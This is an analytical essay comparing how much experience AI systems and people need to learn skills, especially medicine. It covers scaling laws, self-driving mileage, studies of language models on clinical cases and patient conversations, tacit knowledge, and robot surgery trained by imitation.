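Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, identify a specific fault. The formula adds the effects of size and data as if they were independent, and it goes wrong where one is very large and the other very small, which is where the brain would be. Their replacement raises the sum of the two terms to a further power, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

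The saving under the new formula is again (1 + β/α)^(1/β), with new constants, because two models have the same loss only if they have the same sum inside the brackets, so k drops out. Their fits of the old and new formulas to two sets of training runs give savings of roughly 3 to 14 times. Besiroglu and colleagues also had five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses that nobody has explained. If anything, these runs suggest very large networks do worse on very little data than the formula predicts.

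A more serious problem is that many current models aren't compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models on far more data than the optimum, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. On the corrected constants, an infinitely large network could match such a model with about 170 times less data. So some of the headline ratio reflects what companies find economical and is little evidence of how well networks can learn.

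The formula also predicts loss, which is only loosely related to skill. A small fall in loss might help a model learn something new much faster, and the calculation would not show this.

Even so, a factor of 7 or 170 is far smaller than 50,000. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", and that seems right for current networks. Byrnes agrees that the brain isn't just an enormous language model. He grants that the giant-network explanation is coherent, but thinks the brain's wiring and way of learning are too different for it to be true.

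### Learning to drive

Driving is a good test because people learn it late and companies report how far their self-driving cars have gone. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and other estimates run from about 10 to 50. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 10 to 50 hours is 250 to 1,250 miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and adds about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its total is 217,000 to 1.1 million times the teenager's practice. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles by mid-2026 with a system they have to supervise, which is 8 million to 40 million times the teenager's practice.

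These comparisons ignore everything the teenager learned before getting into the car. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's mileage comes to about 11 million hours, roughly 120 times as many, and Tesla's comes to 400 million, about 4,300 times as many. Patel claims a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude even with those 16 years included. That fits Tesla's mileage, but the gap for Waymo's driverless miles is only about two orders of magnitude. Teenagers spend hardly any of their waking hours driving, so counting all of those hours makes the gap look much smaller than counting only driving time would.

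Mileage is also a poor measure of how much experience the systems needed to learn to drive. Waymo's cars covered those 271 million miles without a human driver, so they could already drive when they started. But the total excludes the miles with a safety driver and the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo also trains. The systems could therefore have needed far more or far less driving than the published figure.

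The two learners also don't end up equally good. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's own data show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Some critics quoted there object that Waymo compares cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars, so the result may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes some independent support from a study by the American insurers' research institute, which covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68% fewer crashes overall, although the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers.

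A teenager who has practised for 20 hours is one of the more dangerous drivers on the road. Waymo's system has had far more practice, which the company equates with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, and it now has a better safety record than the average driver. A hospital might gladly use a medical system that needed that much experience to outperform the average doctor, if the system could get the experience without harming patients.

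Another objection is that the computer in a car is small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a formula like Chinchilla's, a network of that size can never get below a certain loss, and Tesla has to collect enormous amounts of data to approach that limit. Some of the mileage would then be making up for the small computer.

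Someone who holds this view estimated a roughly 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, so even under this fairly optimistic guess, the system would learn from 350 to 1,750 times as much driving as a teenager gets.

Byrnes replies that AI systems also do badly in a fair comparison, which counts the teenager's earlier life too. He says that no known general learning program would drive as well as a human after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours of driving. If such a program existed, he says, somebody would have used it already, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He doesn't think a lack of memory or money explains why there isn't one.

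This isn't conclusive, because a company with thousands of cars on the road can collect driving data cheaply and has little reason to build a system that can learn without it. But a program that could learn a new physical skill in 30 hours would be worth a lot of money outside driving too, and plenty of companies would like to sell one. The absence of such a program is decent evidence that nobody yet knows how to build it. Byrnes's opponent also concedes that a few ideas about learning are still missing.

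### The cost of one more skill

For a profession, the lifetime totals matter less than how much training it takes to add a skill to a learner who is already educated. AI models have already been pretrained, just as medical students already know how to talk. Patel argues that AI also does badly on this comparison. He says an educated person doesn't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language, but a pretrained model does.

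Patel's evidence includes job listings from companies such as Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to demonstrate very narrow skills. One listing is for turning old documents into polished Word files, and others are for producing realistic securities filings or market research templates. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write worked examples and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He compares the AI to a student who needs a couple of decades' worth of courses and millions of practice tasks to learn how to polish a Word file. He also cites robotics, where a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended tasks.

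The argument about evolution doesn't explain the gap here, because the model has already been pretrained. The argument about prior knowledge is also weaker, if it applies at all, since the pretraining data includes far more about Word and programming than any student has read. If the model still needs hundreds of teachers, it is making poor use of that data.

But laboratories may buy more examples than their models need to become competent. A laboratory that will sell a skill to millions of customers has good reason to keep buying examples if each batch makes the model slightly more reliable. It also wants the model to handle every kind of Word file, whereas an office worker only has to learn the kinds that one employer uses. Patel cites no experiment that compares how many examples people and models need to reach the same level of skill. Through in-context learning, models can also pick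 up some things, such as an unfamiliar notation, from a single example.

Patel is probably right that AI systems learn less from each example than people do, but how much less is unknown. Forethought also expects AI to still learn less from each example when it first matches people at AI research. A proper test in medicine would give a model that had already read the textbooks cases from one specialty, and count how many it needed to match a resident at each stage of training. For colonoscopy, the human count is already known to be roughly 200 to 250 procedures.

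How much less an AI system learns from each additional example determines whether learning quickly from real cases is practical. Suppose an AI system could learn by following residents, and each resident was recorded for four months, a ninth of a three-year residency.

- If the system needs 10 times as many cases as a person, it has to follow 90 residents for four months.
- If it needs 100 times as many, it has to follow 900.
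- If it needs 1,000 times as many, it has to follow 9,000.
- If it needs a million times as many, it has to follow 9 million, which is more than ten times the number of physicians' and surgeons' jobs in the United States.

Recording 1,000 people for four months, as Forethought proposes, would therefore supply enough cases if AI systems needed 100 times as many as people do, but only about a ninth of the cases required if they needed 1,000 times as many. If they needed 10 or 100 times as many, a large hospital network could record enough within a year. If they needed a million times as many, no amount of recording would be enough, and the system would have to learn most of medicine from sources other than patients.

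## What medicine can be learned from text

Text is the largest source of medical knowledge that doesn't require patients, but the argument for long training rests on the assumption that text leaves out much of a doctor's skill. Language models offer a fairly direct test of this assumption, since they have been trained on more medical text than any doctor has read and have never worked on a ward. They do learn from other people's clinical experience, because their training text includes not only textbooks but also published case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to real patients, and questions and worked answers that AI laboratories pay doctors to write.

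Models now score well on written medical exams. In 2023, ChatGPT answered 65.8% of 509 neurology questions correctly at the first attempt, about the 26th percentile of human test takers, according to *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026). By June 2026, a leading model had scored 92 on standardised medical exams, according to *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026). But exam marks are a poor measure of how useful a model is to a patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) matched exam questions to ten medical scenarios and found that a model's marks on the questions were largely uncorrelated with how well members of the public did when they used it on the scenarios.

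### Diagnosis from a written case

The best evidence that reading teaches more than exam technique is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which Peter Brodeur and colleagues published in Science in April 2026. Five of its six experiments use written cases, including very hard diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine's clinicopathological conferences. Depending on the experiment, the model had to list possible diagnoses, explain its reasoning, estimate probabilities or plan the patient's care.

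The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of a major American teaching hospital. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) read what each record contained at successive stages of the patient's visit and listed the likely diagnoses. Other doctors then judged the lists without knowing who had written them.

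At triage, when the hospital knew least about the patient, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 67.1% of the 76 patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The model also did at least as well as the physicians at later stages, but its lead was largest at triage. With so few patients, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the size of the lead is quite uncertain.

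A model can score well on a published case because it has already read the answer. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff, and found no significant difference. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thinks this makes memorisation unlikely but doesn't rule it out (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*). The emergency records were presumably never public, so memorisation is even less likely to explain the triage result.

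This result counts against the view that clinical judgement comes only from practice. Both physicians had completed their medical training and the model had never treated a patient, yet the model did better on the cases with the least information.

But the task was narrow. The paper limits its conclusions to reasoning about text and calls for prospective trials, which would follow new patients. Carneiro objects to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, because the model only gave second opinions and managed no patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its mistakes fall mostly on elderly people or those who don't speak English, a good average is not very reassuring.

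Producing the records also took a lot of clinical work. Someone had already talked to the patient, taken measurements and decided what was worth writing down. The experiment shows that a model can draw better conclusions than a senior doctor from notes that trained staff have prepared, but not that the model could have produced those notes.

A study from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, seems to contradict the triage result. According to Ta Nea's *Μελέτη έδειξε ότι τα chatbots της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης αποτυγχάνουν* (2026), the researchers gave 21 models 29 standard cases and revealed the information in stages. When the models had only the patient's age, sex and symptoms, they failed to give a suitable list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. They did much better with complete information, but press reports disagree on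 how much. Ta Nea reports that every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, while NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ не справляется с первичной диагностикой пациентов более чем в 80% случаев* gives a range from about 60% to more than 90%, depending on the model.

The two studies probably disagree mostly because they measured different things. Brodeur's 67.1% is the share of cases in which the model found the right diagnosis, while the Boston team judged whether the whole list was suitable. Doctors need a good list to decide which tests to order and which dangerous conditions to rule out. But neither press report gives a score for doctors on the same 29 cases, so it is hard to know how bad an 80% failure rate is.

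### Ordering tests and treating simulated patients

A doctor also has to decide what to find out next. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions using software tools, could do this. Their agent, MIRA, works in a health record system that resembles a hospital's but has no connection to real care. It can question the patient, order and interpret tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and plan an admission. It has more than 85,000 options, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

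The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital stays. A language model played each patient and answered questions using the history in the patient's record. In the version that went to Nature's reviewers, six physicians worked through 311 of these cases in the same system. The agent diagnosed more accurately than the physicians did. It also ordered 51.1% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, compared with 34.6% for the physicians, and 52.8% of the relevant procedures, compared with 37.0%.

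The reviewers' reports on *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which Nature published in the paper's peer review file, were fairly harsh about the comparison with physicians. Four of the six physicians were residents, two were subspecialists and none was board-certified in emergency medicine. The agent matched 94.6% of the patients' existing medications and the physicians only 5.1%, but this most lopsided result means very little, because the agent was told to list every drug, while a physician could sensibly write "continue home meds" and score zero. Versions of GPT-4o marked the answers and may have favoured the agent's style, since the agent ran on the same family of models. One reviewer added that the agent's larger number of tests might reflect a lower threshold for testing, which in a real hospital wastes money and turns up irrelevant findings.

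The reviewers also thought the cases were too tidy. They covered only eight diagnoses, the researchers had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, and every patient had needed admission. When the agent asked for a test that the hospital had never done, the system returned "N/A". A result was available only if one of the real doctors had thought the test worth doing, so the agent also got some information about their judgement. The physicians in the comparison had the same help, so it doesn't explain the agent's lead, but it probably raised both scores above what they would be with a new patient.

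The published paper addresses some of these complaints. One reviewer had objected that the main measures ignored drug interactions and other safety problems, and another had asked about patients who don't need admission. The published abstract reports medication-safe prescribing and appropriate admission decisions, and calls for prospective studies in real settings. The team also renamed the agent, originally called AIDOC. A reviewer wanted the abstract to claim only that the agent had outperformed a group of six physicians in a simulated record system. The final abstract specifies simulations but refers simply to "physicians". Jakob Kather, the corresponding author, is more modest in an announcement by his research centre, EKFZ for Digital Health, comparing such agents to an aeroplane's autopilot, which takes over routine tasks.

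Unlike many real patients, MIRA's can wait indefinitely for the agent to act. Meincke and colleagues used BodyInteract, a commercial simulator for training doctors, in which patients can get worse while the player is thinking. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model with no special medical preparation. The model received screenshots, breathing sounds from a virtual stethoscope and scans, then chose from the same menus as a human player. It played each of four cases 60 times. The researchers compared its results with those from 14,691 runs by medical students and from one emergency physician, who played each case.

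In the simplest case, a woman with diabetes becomes unwell at home because her blood sugar is too low. The model succeeded in all 60 runs and took 177 seconds on average. Students succeeded in 94.9% of theirs and took 285 seconds. The physician took 263 seconds but needed only 6 steps, about half as many as the model, by recognising the problem from the monitoring alone and treating it at once. Across all four cases, the model matched or beat the students on completion, time and diagnostic accuracy, but it talked to the patient less than the students or the physician did.

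The harder cases make this a more serious test than the first case suggests. Students stabilised the pneumonia patient in 78% of runs and the heart failure patient in only 52%. But students are a weak standard for judging whether a model can skip residency, because they haven't done a residency themselves. BodyInteract supplied their data without saying who they were, and some may have been playing casually. The menus also make the test easier, because players can choose from lists of questions and treatments instead of having to think of them. At the end of the blood sugar case, the player picks the diagnosis from four choices.

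Microsoft has reported a similar success for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. In a peer-reviewed study, again under controlled simulation, it was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose cheaper tests, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

### Real records and longer tasks

Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, mistakes and phrases that only the local staff understand. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 sets of real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks include triage, diagnosis, extracting facts from notes and assigning billing codes. When the models were given no worked examples, the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 44.8 out of 100.

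The score of 44.8 is an average over all 87 tasks, each with its own measure of success, so a model that got every task partly right could also score 44.8. Medical Economics is therefore wrong to conclude that the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks. It also compares the score with the 92 on exams, but the two numbers are not on a common scale. Even a careful doctor might score well below 92 on assigning billing codes in the exact form the answer key requires.

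Scores rose a lot when each question came with five worked examples, chosen at random. Of the 95 models, 91 improved, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, so the models more likely learned what the dataset's builders wanted, such as which labels to use and how much detail to give. A good part of the shortfall was therefore probably ignorance of local conventions, which a new resident doesn't know on the first day either. The rest of the shortfall remained even with the examples, and 55.5 is still a poor score.

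Extra medical training didn't reliably help either. MeLLaMA-70B, which was trained specially for medicine, scored 32.3, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 39.1. Wu and colleagues note that many medical models are built on older general models, which accounts for some of the difference. The published scores cover models from 2025 or earlier and are probably out of date, since the public leaderboard has grown to 107 models.

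*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer tasks. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor sent a question to a specialist, who read the patient's record and wrote back. The model has to search the record, interpret what it finds, place orders and write up its advice, which takes an average of 27 actions. Each task has about seven checkpoints, and the model completes the task only if it passes all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest completion rate, at 46.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%.

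The score falls quickly as tasks get longer because every step must be right. If the checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of tasks, since 0.89^6.7 is roughly 0.46. Mistakes tend to cluster, so GPT-5.5 probably passes fewer than 89% of checkpoints, but it must pass well over 46%.

Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, the largest share. In these cases the model often had the right idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. It rarely reached a wrong conclusion. When it failed to take an action, it had usually written the correct order in its note but never placed it. A resident who regularly failed to place orders would be in trouble, despite doing well in an oral exam.

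GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent. It completed 28% of the tasks on all three attempts and about 57% on at least one. So on roughly 29% of the tasks, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same record and instructions. Lack of medical knowledge can't explain those failures, because the model completed the same tasks on other attempts.

Scores on this benchmark are rising quickly. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, completed 27.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 came out in April. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 in detail and found that GPT-5.5 did better because it searched the record more thoroughly and more reliably covered everything the task required, not because it had better clinical knowledge.

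### Conversations with patients

Bean and colleagues ran the clearest test of what happens when a model gets its information from an ordinary person. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave them scenarios such as a 20-year-old student suddenly developing a terrible headache at the cinema. The participants had to say what might be wrong and choose among five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used what they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

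When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to whether people chose the right response.

About a third of the accuracy was lost because users often left out important symptoms, and more was lost when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The replies suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and users were hardly better than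 chance at choosing between them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Patients always leave things out, and getting the rest of the story from them is a large part of a doctor's job. Someone with a terrible headache may not think to mention that it started within seconds, so the doctor asks. The users therefore weren't solely to blame for the poor results, because the models clearly didn't ask enough. The trial doesn't show how much better a doctor would have done with the same participants.

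The models in the trial were old by the time the trial was published. One of the researchers, a general practitioner, says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models for triage suggest the same problems remain, but the article gives no figures for those studies. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

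Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models in place of human users. The chatbots scored higher with these simulated users than with real people, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. This weakens the evidence from MIRA, whose patients were also language models. One of Nature's reviewers similarly objected that questioning such a patient is closer to extracting information from a document than to taking a history.

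Even with simulated patients, models can be poor interviewers. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in a virtual psychiatric clinic. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees outscored the best medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts outscored it by 37. The experts were also more professional interviewers than any of the models. But the best models got higher ratings than the experts for diagnostic rigour, appropriate treatment and empathy, where the experts scored only 1.22 against 2.16 for the best model. Baichuan-M2 is fairly small, so the 27-point gap is better evidence about specialised medical models than about the best general ones.

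### Why models do well on some tests and badly on others

| Study | Main model | Source of the information | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | o1 | Notes by hospital staff | A list of diagnoses | 67% at triage, against 50% and 55% for two physicians |
| Ferber and colleagues | GPT-4o family, in the first version | Simulated patient and record | Diagnosis, orders and treatment | More accurate diagnoses than the physicians |
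| Meincke and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simulator menus, images and sound | A stable patient within 20 minutes | As good as students or better |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Real clinical text | Short answers, labels and summaries | 44.8 out of 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Real patient records | A complete consultation with orders | 46% of tasks |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | Members of the public | Advice that the user understands | Users named fewer conditions than the control group |

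Part of the pattern comes from how the studies scored the models. The studies in which models did well compared them with people, while BRIDGE and PhysicianBench compared them with an answer key. MIRA's 52.8% of relevant procedures would look like a failure without the physicians' 37.0% for comparison, and o1's triage score would look mediocre without the two attendings' scores. Specialists might also miss some of the seven checkpoints in a PhysicianBench task. The scores of 44.8 and 46% therefore show that models make many mistakes on real clinical material, but not that they make more than doctors do.

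The trial with members of the public doesn't have this problem, because it had a human control group, and the chatbots did no good compared with that group. The models had the medical knowledge to solve the scenarios but lacked the information they needed about each case. In the emergency records, trained staff had already collected that kind of information and put it into the form that models process best. MIRA and the Wharton model had to request information, but the system they used answered every permitted question clearly and never forgot a symptom.

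Longer tasks are harder because errors accumulate. A list of diagnoses is a single answer and can include a couple of bad guesses as long as the right one is there, but a consultation on PhysicianBench fails if the agent forgets one dose. Models sometimes succeed at long tasks, as the simulator runs show, but a simulated emergency has a fairly obvious goal and shows the player whether the patient is improving. A consultation gives no such signal when an order is missing.

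It also matters whether someone has to act on the answer. Nobody treated a patient on the basis of o1's lists, so a good idea was enough for full credit. On PhysicianBench, an order that exists only in a note earns no credit, and in the trial with the public, a correct suggestion didn't help if the user overlooked it. Doctors have trouble using a model's advice too. In one of Brodeur's experiments on planning care, physicians scored 34% without GPT-4 and 41% with it, on average no better than the 42% GPT-4 scored alone. Bean and colleagues cite two other studies, one on chest X-rays and one on diagnosis, in which doctors with AI help did worse than the AI by itself.

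Text therefore contains more of medicine than the argument for long training implies. In a small study at one hospital, models that had learned from text, apparently without seeing any patients, diagnosed from written notes about as well as senior doctors. People spend much of residency acquiring that skill. The evidence is much weaker that models can work independently from start to finish, and weakest that they can take a useful history from a real person.

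These gaps need different remedies. An agent that forgets to place an order could learn to check its work by practising on stored records, and the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that general improvements to models fix some of these faults anyway. Stored records are much less useful for learning to interview patients, because they mostly contain what the doctor wrote afterwards, not the conversation.

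## Skills that are not written down

Language models can learn a good deal of medicine from text, but nobody learns from a book how a tense abdomen feels or how hard to pull on a gallbladder. A machine may still be able to learn such skills from scans, videos or records of how a surgeon's instruments move. People who argue for long training cite these skills as a reason for an apprenticeship, but an apprenticeship is necessary only where recordings of the work would not be enough.

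The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who trained as a doctor before becoming a chemist and then a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist watching the road relies on many small muscular adjustments, but usually can't say what they are. Polanyi calls knowledge tacit to the extent that we can't tell which particulars we rely on while attending to the whole. Doctors use tacit knowledge when they tap on a patient's chest and judge what lies beneath by sound and touch. Polanyi thought that a textbook's list of symptoms is useless until a student has learned to apply it at the bedside, and that students can learn to diagnose only by practising under a teacher.

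But some of his own evidence suggests that people can acquire tacit knowledge without a teacher. In experiments from around 1950, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock after the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. They had learned from examples and consequences alone. Neural networks similarly learn to classify images from labelled examples, without anyone stating a rule. An expert's inability to explain a skill was a huge obstacle when programmers had to write out every rule, but it is a much smaller one for a system that learns from examples.

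The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides Polanyi's idea into three kinds:

- Relational knowledge is something people could state but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the learner needs it.
- Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- Collective knowledge comes from living in a community. It includes judgements that depend on the social setting, such as what counts as kind behaviour in a doctor.

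In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins argues that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. He says most skills combine all three, and uses a master baker as an example. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but in his view it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Learners can't easily tell the three kinds apart, because each feels like something they can get only by spending time with a person who has it. This may be part of why apprenticeship seems indispensable.

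### Reading images

Patel's story of the biologist and the AI researcher is about perception. The biologist had to tell macrophages, immune cells that swallow microbes and debris, from dots that only looked like them, and the researcher thought it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel doesn't deny that a network could learn the task, but he objects to the cost of training a model separately for each of a job's many small tasks, which can also change from one day to the next.

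The AI researcher's half of the argument has held up well in medicine. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review of Collins's book, the physician Stephen Henry doubted that a machine could reliably identify a rash that kept changing its shape, colour and place on the body. He thought a person with the relevant collective knowledge would probably have to tell the machine when the rash was there. In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford trained a network on 129,450 images of skin disease, without anyone having to write down what dermatologists look for. It was about as accurate as 21 dermatologists at distinguishing cancers from harmless growths. This wasn't quite the test Henry had in mind, because a growth stays where it is and someone had already chosen what to photograph.

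The network was trained on about nine times as many examples as a dermatology resident gets, if the resident sees 20 patients a day, 240 days a year, for three years (14,400 patients). The comparison is rough, because a resident can also feel a growth and ask how long it has been there, and the network had already been trained on more than a million ordinary photographs. Still, if AI systems need only about ten times as many cases as people do, hospitals can supply them.

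General pretraining has also reduced the need for special labels. In 2022, Ekin Tiu and colleagues took a model that had learned from ordinary pictures and captions, and trained it further on 377,110 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. Nobody labelled the images for the purpose. On five conditions, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists. It still needed so many images that a resident reading 50 a day, 250 days a year, would take 30 years to get through them. But hospitals had produced them all in the course of ordinary work, so the extra cost of training the model was low.

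AI is harder to compare with radiologists in routine practice, where the two usually work together. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer from one group's mammograms and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. These radiologists found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings, than radiologists using the standard method, in which two of them read every mammogram. This is strong evidence that the system is useful, but the trial didn't measure how well it would do alone, because radiologists still made the decisions.

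There is also support for Patel's half of the argument. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, so they may have relied partly on local differences unrelated to the lungs. A radiologist who changes jobs has to get used to new machines but is not expected to retrain from scratch.

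The macrophage problem is probably easy on its own. Labelling 1,000 dots at five seconds each would take the biologist about 83 minutes. But if her job includes a hundred such tasks, the labelling would take about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Someone would also have to build and check each classifier, and repeat some of the work when the laboratory changes its stain. A new colleague might learn the same distinction from a dozen examples and a remark about the edge of the cell. If a pretrained model could learn it from 50 labelled dots, the labelling for all hundred tasks would take about seven hours, and Patel's objection would be much weaker. Perception therefore seems to require the right images more than an apprenticeship, but collecting those images for every small task may still take too much work.

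### Surgery by imitation

Surgery is a better test of physical skill. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a da Vinci, a surgical robot that a surgeon normally controls by hand, to do part of a gallbladder removal. They used imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded human movements. The robot had to grasp the neck of the gallbladder, place three clips on each of two tubes (usually the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood), and cut each tube. Including the return movements between clips and cuts, this makes 17 steps.

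*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI website, describes the system's two networks. Every three seconds, a planning network processes recent camera images and issues an instruction in words. The instruction may name the next step or correct a mistake, for example by telling the robot to move its right arm to the right. A second network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

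*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot's training data. It consists of about 20 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders, with more than 18,000 demonstrations averaging about four seconds each. (*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives about 17 hours and 16,000 demonstrations.) The demonstrators were two research assistants with no clinical role, whom a surgical resident had taught to do these steps. One of them recorded about 94% of the demonstrations. The robot therefore learned from people who had not gone through medical school or residency and had learned only this part of the operation.

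The assistants got about 540 demonstrations from each gallbladder by repeating every step many times, using clips that didn't lock and not fully closing the scissors. This kept the number of organs to about what a human trainee might work through, but the number of repetitions was still far higher than a trainee's.

The robot then completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. The planning network was right about the next step 97% of the time and about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot moved less than an expert surgeon, and more smoothly, but was nearly 41% slower.

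Eight successes out of eight is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A robot that failed one operation in four would still have about a 10% chance (0.75^8) of eight successes in a row. The task also left out much of what makes the operation difficult. The gallbladders were no longer inside an animal, so nothing bled or moved with breathing. People had already separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue, and they reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. According to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*, the robot's extra cameras were also too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery.

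Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the gallbladders because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. A surgeon can't exclude a patient for that reason, and these are the cases in which someone might cut the wrong tube. Surgical training is in large part meant to teach surgeons to recognise such cases and decide what to do, and the demonstrations contained no examples of this.

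A newer experiment got further with live animals. Surgeons perform most keyhole operations with hand-held instruments, and the only record left afterwards is the video. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, built a small unit that attaches to an ordinary instrument and records its angle, its depth and how far its jaws are open. Surgeons used it to record 849 demonstrations, totalling 135 minutes, while removing the appendix from four live rabbits. A robot trained on these recordings then attempted the operation on four other live rabbits, including the cut, which it made by heating the tissue with an electric current. It succeeded in three, taking 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safeguard on the robot's joints stopped it before it began, and people completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

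This experiment suggests that not every recording is good enough to train a robot. When Yee and colleagues estimated an instrument's position from video, the typical error was 10.7 mm, compared with 1.4 mm in depth for their unit. They also trained a robot on recordings whose sensors were slightly out of sync, which produced depth errors of about 2.7 mm. In simulated tests, this robot lifted the appendix in 19% of runs, compared with 81% when the data was properly aligned. Surgical video is plentiful, but it may lack the most important information for this kind of training.

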